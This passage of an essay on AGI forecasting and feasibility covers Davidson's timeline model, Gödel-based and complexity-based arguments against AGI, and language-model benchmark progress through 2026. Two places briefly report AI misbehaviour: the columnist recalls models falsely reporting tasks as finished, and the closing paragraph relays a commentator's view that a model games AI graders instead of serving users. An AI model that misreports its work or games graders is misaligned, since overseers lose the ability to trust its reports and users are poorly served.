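Davidson considered all these arguments fairly weak and favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of the model, points out that the choice of comparisons greatly affects the conclusions. Someone who compared AGI with immortality or teleportation would choose a much smaller f. Davidson chose his range after learning that 64 years of work had failed, and he has acknowledged that this may have made it too low. If it did, the model counts part of the evidence from failure twice.

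### Counting researchers or computing power

A year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. In another version of the model, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. Davidson used percentages because his uncertainty about how much work AGI would take spanned several factors of ten.

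American research as a whole grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and Davidson estimated that AI research was growing by 11%. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years of failure then count as about 159 years, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or about 8%. Faster growth adds to both the past failures and the future attempts, but on balance it doubles the forecast.

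In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson took GPT-3, whose training cost about $4.6 million, as the largest system in 2020. He expected computation to become 100 times cheaper by 2036 and spending on one system to reach between $100 million and $100 billion. The largest system would then use about 2,000 to 2 million times as much computation as GPT-3.

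The central estimate in this version is 15%. Part of the increase comes from the fast growth in computation. Most of the rest comes from starting the count late in some of the calculations, which excludes most of the failures. Those calculations start when developers could afford enough computation to run and test a program as demanding as a human brain.

### The chance that AGI is impossible

All these versions imply that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying. Davidson also considered the possibility that it never will. If AGI is impossible, every year is certain to end in failure, so each failure makes this possibility more likely compared with the others.

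Suppose you begin with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and an 80% chance that Laplace's rule applies. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of 64 failures in a row is 1/65, so after those failures the chance that AGI is impossible rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8/65), or 94%. With f = 1/300 instead, the chance of 64 failures is 82% even if AGI is possible, so the chance that it is impossible rises only to 23%.

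| First-trial probability, if AGI is possible | Chance that AGI is impossible, after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 1.1% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 21% | 1.2% |

The most optimistic starting point produces the lowest forecast in the table, because anyone who was sure that AGI would come quickly if it was possible at all now has to conclude that it is probably impossible. Davidson thinks it unreasonable to draw such a strong conclusion from 64 years of work, and takes this as a reason to keep f below 1/20. The same failures also support the view that AGI is possible but needs several centuries of work, and we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

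For his overall estimate, Davidson gave 30% of the initial weight to each of the three ways of counting trials and 10% to AGI being impossible, then adjusted these weights for the failures up to 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With other inputs that he considered reasonable, the chance by 2036 ranged from 1% to 18%. If AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the chance by 2036 would fall to 4.6%, largely because fewer years would remain.

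### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. Each failure lowers the estimate for the next year, so AGI appears to have been more likely in 1957 than in any later year. Almost nobody would accept this, because early researchers lacked the computers, data and methods that their successors had.

Davidson tested a more realistic version in which AGI requires several separate achievements, such as human-level vision and human-level planning. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25%. Requiring several achievements makes early success very unlikely, so more of the 25% falls in later decades. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100. The increase is small because the calculation includes no information about how many of the achievements researchers have already made. If we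 knew that many difficult ones remained, the chance would be lower.

A more serious weakness is that the model ignores partial progress. In 2021, Davidson thought the best systems were not nearly capable enough to justify the chance the model gave of AGI in the next few years. Systems have become far more capable since then, but in the basic version of the model 2026 is just another year of failure, like 1976.

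Computer vision shows how much this can matter. At the end of 2011, after 45 years of failure since the Summer Vision Project, the formula would have given only a 4% chance of near-human object recognition by 2015, even with a generous f of 1/50. Someone who had followed the growth of ImageNet and the falling cost of graphics cards would have had reason to expect a higher chance. One case chosen in hindsight can't refute the model, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Davidson suggested a fairer test, which would apply the method to technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important.

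Partial progress can also mislead. Chess programs improved for decades without bringing researchers much closer to general intelligence. Davidson left evidence of partial progress out of his estimate because people disagree about how to interpret it. He meant the estimate to be a starting point that other evidence could raise or lower.

Failure can even raise the chance that the next attempt will succeed. Suppose you have lost your keys and there is a 50% chance that they are in one of ten drawers, or 5% for each drawer. If the first seven are empty, the chance that the keys are in the drawers at all falls from 50% to 23%, but the chance for the next drawer rises to almost 8%, because there are fewer places the keys could be.

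The search for AGI would be similar if we knew roughly where it had to end. Davidson considered someone who thinks that AGI will take more computation than running a human brain for two weeks (about 10^21 operations) and probably less than all the computation in animals' nervous systems during evolution (about 10^41). If this person gives a 20% chance to even larger amounts and spreads the other 80% evenly over the 20 tenfold increases in that range, each increase has a 4% chance of being enough. The failures up to GPT-3 raise the chance for the next tenfold increase to about 4.5%. This approach gives AGI a 15% chance by 2036 with the lower forecast of spending and 29% with the higher one. Those figures depend on the upper limit, and a system with as much computation as evolution could still fail if nobody knew how to use that computation.

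Davidson's model is most useful for checking arguments that rely only on the length of the delay. People sometimes reason that because researchers have gone 70 years without building AGI, they will probably need about another 70. Laplace's rule implies roughly this, but it can be badly wrong when there are other reasons to expect a long or short wait. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Nobody would expect it to come down in another month, because most buildings last much longer.

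## Arguments that the difficulty is permanent, 1961 to 2025

In Davidson's model, each year of failure raises the probability that AGI is impossible, but the model includes no reason why it would be. Philosophers and scientists have offered reasons to think the difficulty is permanent or at least very deep. These reasons support three different claims, which people often confuse. The first is that no computer could ever have general intelligence. The second is that a suitable program may exist, but finding it would take more computation than anyone will ever have. The third is that AGI is feasible but needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

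The claims lead to different forecasts. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible should expect every attempt to fail, while someone who thinks one idea is missing could expect AGI within a few years of finding that idea.

### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are sets of axioms with exact rules for deriving further statements. For any such system that includes simple arithmetic, he showed how to write a statement that amounts to "This system cannot prove this statement." If the system proved that statement, it would contradict itself by also proving the opposite. A consistent system never does this, so it cannot prove the statement, and the statement is therefore true.

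Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine:

1. A machine applies definite rules to definite starting assumptions, so we could write down everything it can prove as a formal system.
2. If this system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it has a Gödel statement that the machine cannot prove.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the statement is true.
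4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

An engineer could add the missing statement to the machine as a new axiom, but the improved machine would have a new Gödel statement. Even a machine with a rule for producing an endless series of Gödel statements would have another one outside the series. Lucas compared the debate to a game in which his opponent has to name a particular machine and Lucas then finds something it can't do.

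### Whether people know that they are consistent

The weak point is step 3. Gödel's theorem shows that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too, as Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. To conclude that the statement is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so a person whose reasoning was such a system could not prove it either.

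If someone gave you a million pages of rules and said they described your own mathematical reasoning, you could, with enough patience, write the Gödel statement for those rules. But you couldn't tell whether it was true unless you knew that the rules contained no contradiction. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that the rules of a human mind might be too complicated for people even to write the statement. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help write it. Their help would not show that the rules contained no contradiction.

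Hilary Putnam, another philosopher, suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem doesn't apply. Lucas answered that an inconsistent system can prove any statement, whereas people reject contradictions when they notice them. He thought our inconsistencies were like the occasional malfunctions of a machine. But people can hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. Lucas himself mentioned early set theory, which seemed like common sense until mathematicians found a contradiction in it. He thought we must assume we are consistent in order to think at all, which may be true, but it doesn't follow that we know we are consistent.

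People also have limits like the one Lucas found in machines. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can see that this is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), Whiteley called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick".

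Even if Lucas was right about what minds are, his argument gives no reason to expect engineers to fail at building AGI. He accepted that machines could simulate any particular mind-like behaviour and might outdo people in nearly every respect. No occupation requires people to prove their own Gödel statements. He also accepted that a very complicated artefact might develop a mind, though he would then stop calling it a machine. No achievement by a computer could therefore count against him, because he could either point to a statement it couldn't prove or deny that it was a machine.

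### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose wanted an argument that did not require anyone to check the million pages. He gave one in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, and Penrose (1996) restated it in a reply to critics. Let F be a formal system that contains every method of proof humans could in principle accept. A mathematician can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F. I trust my methods of proof, so F must be sound, which means that it proves only true statements.
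2. Add the statement "I am F" to F, and call the larger system F′. On my supposition the added statement is true, so F′ is sound as well, and its Gödel statement is true.
3. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel statement, yet I have just worked out that the statement is true, using only F and the supposition that I am F.
4. I can therefore do something that F′ cannot, so I am not F.

Chalmers considered this argument much better than Lucas's, because the mathematician never has to inspect F. But he concluded that it wrongly assumes we know we are sound, an assumption that produces a contradiction even without supposing that we are computers. The sentence G, "I do not believe G," shows why. If I believed G, I would believe something false. So if I am certain that I never believe anything false, I can conclude that I don't believe G. But that conclusion is G itself, so I now believe G, which makes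 it false. Any reasoner who is certain of being sound runs into this contradiction, whether or not it is a computer, so Penrose can't attribute his contradiction to the supposition that he is F.

Penrose replied that people can safely be certain of their soundness about one limited kind of statement, that a particular computation will never stop. G is not a statement of that kind, so this reply blocks Chalmers's contradiction. But Penrose's argument still depends on mathematicians being certain that all their methods for proving that computations never stop are sound. Their record is a reason for doubt. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody showed it was wrong until 1890.

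Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that he is concerned with an ideal of mathematical understanding that individuals, and even the whole profession, may not reach. But AGI only has to match actual mathematicians. Penrose grants that it may not seem unreasonable to regard real mathematicians as computers striving for a non-computable ideal, though he doubts that computers could recognise the ideal well enough to approach it.

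The argument still has defenders. Mind Matters (2025) argues that if there were an algorithm for mathematical insight, it would be the same for everyone, so everyone could understand it. But people can share a process without understanding it. For example, they all digest food by much the same chemistry, and most of them could not describe it.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are absolutely unsolvable mathematical problems of a certain type. Koellner notes that Gödel called this a "mathematically established fact". Reaching Lucas's conclusion requires ruling out the unsolvable problems, which the theorem does not do.

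Penrose's position is easier to test than Lucas's. He thinks the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate, probably quantum effects in tiny tubes inside neurons. If an emulation of a mathematician's brain on an ordinary computer did original mathematics as well as she did, that would be strong evidence against him.

### Minds as complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), AI company founder Jobst Landgrebe and philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible for a different mathematical reason. They say the brain is a complex system, like the weather and the stock market, and argue that nobody can model such systems well enough to run them inside a computer.

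In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists the features of complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith consider decisive. The parts of a complex system change over time, as do their interactions and the boundary between the system and its surroundings. Different kinds of parts play different roles, and all the basic physical forces may be involved. A steady supply of energy stops the system from settling down, and its average behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do next.

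The system is also chaotic, meaning that small differences at the start can become large ones later. If an error in a weather model doubles every day, an error of 0.1% grows to about 100% in ten days. Better instruments that make the first error a thousand times smaller would extend the forecast by only another ten days.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to AGI in two ways. They argue that a machine could cope with complex surroundings, as people do, only with an adequate model of those surroundings, and that it could imitate the brain only with an adequate model of the brain. They think neither model is possible.

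Jonathan Simon answers the first argument by questioning how well people cope. Nobody can predict exactly where a hurricane will go or reliably beat the stock market. People rely on rough, often mistaken approximations, and their best tools for dealing with hurricanes include computer models. If people can cope with rough models, a machine may not need perfect ones either, and if they can't, AGI doesn't have to cope to match them.

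He replies to the second argument that how accurate an imitation must be depends on its purpose. A model has to match a particular hurricane closely to predict where it will reach land, but it only has to behave as hurricanes generally do to produce a realistic one. Similarly, copying a particular person's mind might require impossible accuracy, but AGI built from scratch doesn't copy anyone, so the argument would count at most against whole brain emulation of a particular person.

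He also doubts that computers lack the features on the list. Simple simulated worlds can have most of them, and so can neural networks during training, when the weights keep changing and small differences can lead the network to a different solution. His example of NASA steering spacecraft to asteroids is less convincing. It shows that engineers can often approximate equations they can't solve exactly, but a spacecraft's path is far more predictable than a brain.

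Landgrebe and Smith accept that the barrier could be removed. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) quotes Smith as saying that this would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. AGI built with existing mathematics would therefore prove them wrong. They also argue that machines will never master human language, but today's language models already make that doubtful in the ordinary sense of "master".

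### A proof that learning is intractable

A program with general intelligence might exist and still be practically impossible to find. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They say that AI systems built in the near future are at best "decoys".

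Their theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person. She has a way of drawing examples, each of which pairs a situation with what somebody did in it. She has to find a program no longer than a set limit that does slightly better than guessing in new situations:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here A is the program, s is a new situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours suitable in s. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the size n of the situation's description grows, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². If there are four possible behaviours and one is suitable, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program needs to succeed only 25.01% of the time. Meeting this standard is far easier than building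 AGI, so a proof that even this is out of reach would be impressive.

A problem is intractable if every method of solving it takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. The table compares a method that needs n³ steps with one that needs 2^n, on a computer that does a billion steps a second.

| Size n | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
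| 20 | 8 millionths of a second | 1 thousandth of a second |
| 50 | 0.1 thousandths of a second | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 thousandth of a second | 40 trillion years |

The proof uses a reduction, which means showing that a fast method for one problem would also solve another, here called Perfect-vs-Chance, that experts believe has no fast solution. The input to Perfect-vs-Chance is strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which is true.

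Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", then test the program it finds on new strings. If a perfect program exists, her method should find a program that beats the coin by a detectable margin. If none exists, whatever it finds will fail the test. She could therefore settle Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Computer scientists have good reason to think that nobody can do so, and van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that no fast learning method exists.

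The conclusion rests partly on the standard but unproved assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast solution to it would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Few computer scientists would object to that assumption. The controversial assumption is that Dr. Ingenia's method must work on examples generated by any fast program, including strings and labels that have nothing to do with people. Neerlandistiek (2024) reports that van Rooij presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

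### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that this assumption makes the proof fail. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and natural images have regular patterns. A method could learn from examples of human behaviour and still be useless on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. Dr. Ingenia could not then use the method to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the proof would not rule the method out.

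He shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that learning to recognise those photographs is intractable, yet a neural network did so in 2012. The proof would even apply to learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

Some cases of a difficult general problem can be easy, so it is a mistake to treat them all as difficult. Suppose you are choosing which of 100 people to invite to a party, subject to conditions such as "invite Ann, Ben or Cara". There are 2^100 possible guest lists, and no known method can quickly find a suitable one for every possible set of conditions. But if each condition mentions only two people, the problem is easy. If you must invite Ann or Ben and you leave out Ann, you have to invite Ben, which may settle whether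 you invite Cara, and so on. A program can follow these consequences without trying all the lists.

Even the harder version is often manageable in practice. Engineers use programs of this kind to check chip designs with hundreds of thousands of yes-or-no variables, because the conditions from real designs have structure. A problem designed to defeat the same programs can do so with a few hundred variables. To show that AGI is infeasible, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour resembles the deliberately difficult cases.

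They might try to do this by pointing to human behaviour that is hard to learn from examples. A person with pen and paper can encrypt a message with a secret key, and nobody could learn to predict the result without the key. But another person couldn't do that either, so AGI wouldn't need to. Guerzhoy adds that even complicated calculations may become easier to learn if the examples include a person's intermediate steps.

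The theorem does support the more modest conclusion that no method can learn everything from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. A successful method needs assumptions that suit its subject, as convolutional networks have for pictures. Nobody has proved that suitable assumptions for general intelligence exist or that people can find them, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to.

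Members of van Rooij's group have continued to rely on the theorem, emphasising that human thought can handle an unbounded range of situations. This explains why they care how the difficulty grows, but it doesn't show that human behaviour lacks the structure that makes learning easier.

No single AI system could refute the theorem, because it concerns how computation grows as problems get larger without limit, and the computation might become unmanageable only for problems larger than those people deal with. The practical claim is easier to test. If it is right, extending a learned system to longer and more varied human tasks should soon require impossible amounts of computation. A system that matched people across unfamiliar tasks, using computation that grew only moderately as the tasks got longer, would be strong evidence against the claim.

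### The missing idea

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that AGI must be possible but that nobody knows how to start building it. In *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay in the magazine *Aeon*, he argued that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object as closely as we like. The brain is a physical object, he reasoned, so some program must be able to do what it does. This contradicts Penrose, who thinks the physics of the brain goes beyond computation.

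Deutsch argued that researchers lacked a theory of creativity, the ability to produce new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism, not by generalising from experience. As an example, he noted that for most of his life every calendar he saw gave a year beginning with "19", yet he was not surprised when the years began with "20", because he understood how calendars work. He concluded that programs that only extrapolate from past observations would never become AGI, however much people improved them. He thought a single idea might be enough, but that it would have to be one of the best anyone had ever had.

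The calendar example shows only that a learner must find the right pattern, since a program that had learned how counting works would expect 2000 to follow 1999. And evolution produced creative people without any theory of creativity.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, replied in the same year in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He agreed that AGI was possible but did not think it required a philosophical breakthrough. He blamed weak hardware, too little funding for AGI research, and the difficulty of getting many components, such as memory, perception and planning, to work closely together. He thought researchers already had many of the right components and that general intelligence would emerge from combining them. His own attempt, a project called OpenCog, has not produced AGI, though it arguably never had the money or computers he thought necessary.

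Other researchers hold narrower versions of Deutsch's view. Yann LeCun, for example, argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. All these claims are hard to test unless their supporters say in advance what the missing idea must make possible, because otherwise they can call whatever change finally works the missing idea. Deutsch does say that it must make a system able to create new explanations. If a system trained with existing methods, and only on physics written before 1905, worked out special relativity and defended it against objections, that would be strong evidence that researchers already had the idea he thought was missing.

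## What language models changed and what remained hard, 2022 to 2026

While Deutsch and Goertzel argued about whether AGI needed a new idea, other researchers were scaling up an old one, predicting the next word of a text. In November 2022 OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and millions of people could talk to a program with much of the everyday knowledge Lenat's team had spent decades typing in.

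### Knowledge from predicting text

Suppose a training text contains "She knocked the cup off the table and the coffee spilled." The model receives the words through "coffee" and gives every possible next word a probability. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. The loss is 4.6 if it gave "spilled" a probability of 1%, and 0.7 if it gave 50%. The training program then adjusts the weights to make "spilled" slightly more likely after words like these.

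Learning grammar alone reduces the loss a little, because it makes "the" an unlikely next word. But "sang" is as grammatical as "spilled", so a model predicts better if its weights also reflect what happens to liquid in a falling cup. Training on trillions of words likewise favours weights that help predict texts about medicine, contracts or birthday parties. Nobody has to enter the facts or decide which of six senses of "small" applies to a grebe's wings.

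Knowledge gained this way has disadvantages that Cyc's didn't. It is spread over billions of weights, so nobody can look up a false statement and correct it. Training also rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. A model asked about an obscure judge may produce a false biography that closely resembles a real one.

A language model trained only to predict text may follow a question with more questions, as on an exam page. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers.

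### Trial and error on checkable tasks

From about 2024, developers relied increasingly on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to improve models' reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's flagship model of September 2026 combines years of work on text prediction, reinforcement learning and making models do what people intend.

In one common version, the model gets a problem with a known answer, such as the price of eight cups if three cost £7.50. It writes out 16 attempts, and a program scores each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four attempts end in £20, the average score is 0.25. The training program then makes the steps in those four attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 (1 − 0.25), and the steps in the other twelve less likely, with a weight of 0.25. After many thousands of problems, the model more often splits a problem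 into parts, checks its work and abandons a bad approach.

This combination helps with the combinatorial explosion. Newell and Simon's programs needed people to supply rules for choosing promising steps. A language model has already learned roughly which steps people usually take, and trial and error improves its choices.

The method needs a way to check answers, and the model has to succeed at least occasionally. If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. A program can easily check a sum, a proof in a formal language or software that has to pass tests, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether a research question is worth asking.

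### The Winograd schemas

One test of common sense shows how quickly text prediction changed the field. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces the test to a 2011 proposal by the computer scientist Hector Levesque. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both, so the reader has to know something about putting objects into containers.

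Levesque wanted an alternative to the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in conversation and can do well by joking or changing the subject. Each schema has one right answer, and guessing is right only half the time. Lenat's two sentences about police and demonstrators work the same way, and he had argued that statistics about words could not determine the right answers.

According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat random guessing correctly answered 57.1% of the original 285 Winograd schema examples in 2018, about 20 more examples than guessing would get on average. In 2019, a language model further trained on similar problems got 90.1%, close to human accuracy.

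That counts against Lenat's view, at least for sentences like these. Even Marcus and Ernest Davis, long-standing critics of deep learning who were among Kocijan's co-authors, called the challenge defeated. But the test was easier than it looked. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can work out what "they" refers to just from having learned that "lions" and "predators" often occur together. Researchers suggested requiring an explanation with each answer, but good questions of that kind are hard to write and free-form explanations are hard to mark.

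### The first two ARC tests

Chollet designed his coloured-grid puzzles so that memorised knowledge would be of little use. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, reports that scores on the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, stayed below 20% until 2024. That year, a contest with a $600,000 prize for passing 85% attracted more than 1,430 teams. The winner scored 55.5% with limited computing power. By September 2026, several large models had scored 98.5%.

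A high score on the ARC puzzles doesn't have to mean general intelligence. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, slightly more than the ImageNet network of 2012, that trained only on ARC puzzles. Its designers built in the two-dimensional layout of the grids. After a little over four hours of training and testing on one chip, it solved about 76% of a public set of the original puzzles, with two guesses at each. It got only about 17% on the next version of the test, and it can't do anything except ARC puzzles.

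The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 combine several rules. When Chollet and colleagues described it in May 2025, the best score was 3.0%. The best contest entries that year repeatedly proposed, checked and revised their answers. The winner reached 24% with limited computing power. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%, and its GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November.

### Learning an unknown game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version of the test, warns that developers can train models on data aimed at any fixed set of puzzles, however carefully designed. The new version therefore consists of small games without instructions. In the preview, described in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), each game had eight to ten levels, and each level added to the rules.

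A player starts with a grid of coloured squares and a few possible actions. Suppose pressing "up" moves a small blue square and also turns a distant door red. The player has to work out which square they control, what the door does, and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. One of the real games is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games to set a human baseline. People could solve every game. The score also depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people, so trying actions at random results in a low score.

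The best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026. Two newer models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July, despite its 92.5% on the second test. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% and solved five games that no model had solved before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%.

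### Why one model got both 62.7% and 99.9%

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same set of games, with a different harness. A harness is the program that connects a model to its task, and the two together make an agent. The Infobae column *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) compares the model to an expert locked in a room who can only pass notes under the door, and the harness to whoever reads the notes, runs the errands and decides what information to send back.

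A language model retains nothing from earlier requests except what the harness sends again. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed.

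| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra worked out much of what the signals meant but lost part of that work between moves. ARC Prize considers the information in that harness sufficient to solve every game, so missing signals do not explain the lower scores. The Adapter was also cheaper, and on runs that succeeded with both harnesses it used 49% fewer tokens, partly because Astra did not have to repeat its reasoning.

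OpenAI had complained about this problem in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company reported that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly.

Both sides have a good case. Only the Standard scores show how much the models themselves improved, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 to 62.7% for Astra in two months. Many reports compared GPT-5.6's Standard score with Astra's Adapter score of 99.9%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage did too. But the Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions under which humans played, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

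By 20 November, ARC Prize listed scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It did not say which harness each score used, and its entry for GPT-6 matches the Adapter result, so these scores can't be compared with the 62.7%. Some smaller models still failed the third test. Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% on it but 81.7% on the second, so skill at puzzles with worked examples is not enough to learn an unfamiliar game.

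With the Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient. Astra's result is strong evidence that a model can learn the rules of a new game quickly, but it doesn't make Astra a more efficient learner than a person by Chollet's definition, which also counts earlier experience. Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

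### Learning from experience after training

Within a game, Astra learned by adding to the text it could consult, while its weights stayed the same. On Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-part measure of AGI, storing new long-term memories is the only part in which GPT-5 got nothing. The scores for each part are out of 10:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
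| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The largest gains were in reasoning, mathematics, and hearing and speech. Answers to mathematics problems and reasoning puzzles are easy to check, so the gains there fit the account of trial-and-error training. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave the GPT-4 and GPT-5 scores in August 2026. Newer models would probably score higher in several parts, but the total can't exceed 90 while the score for memory storage remains zero.

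Many products save notes about earlier conversations and look them up when they seem relevant. This works for facts, such as a client's preferred format, but less well for skills, because people can't fully describe what they know how to do, as Polanyi pointed out. After a year in a job, an employee has learned things they couldn't write down in a handover document.

One could test whether a model learns from experience by having it do an unfamiliar job for a month, then comparing it with a fresh copy that has only the written instructions and the first model's notes. If the two do equally well, the month taught the model nothing beyond what is in the notes. A person who has done the job would normally beat a newcomer with the same notes. Companies can retrain their models on records of past work, but that usually produces a new version for everyone months later, whereas a person learns while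 doing the job.

### Reliability over long work

The Infobae columnist, who builds AI systems for companies, recalls that until 2025 a model would go wrong if he left it alone for ten steps. It would report that it had finished without checking, or forget the middle of a long task. Models and harnesses have improved enough for agents to work for days, but the agents still make mistakes that a careful professional would not.

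A single score doesn't show how consistent a system is. In IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of a set of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, this would mean a 91% chance of success on each attempt (0.91^5 is about 0.62). At the other extreme, the model might always get the same 62.5% right and the rest wrong. A user could learn to avoid questions the model always fails, but if it fails at random, someone has to check every answer.

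Factual accuracy is another weakness. In November 2026, the best model scored 54 on a test that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, with possible scores from −100 to 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

Models also misjudge what people want. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user asked for. He also thinks it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wants. If he is right, this is a new form of the shortcut problem that Geirhos and colleagues described, in which the model exploits the grader instead of patterns in its training pictures.

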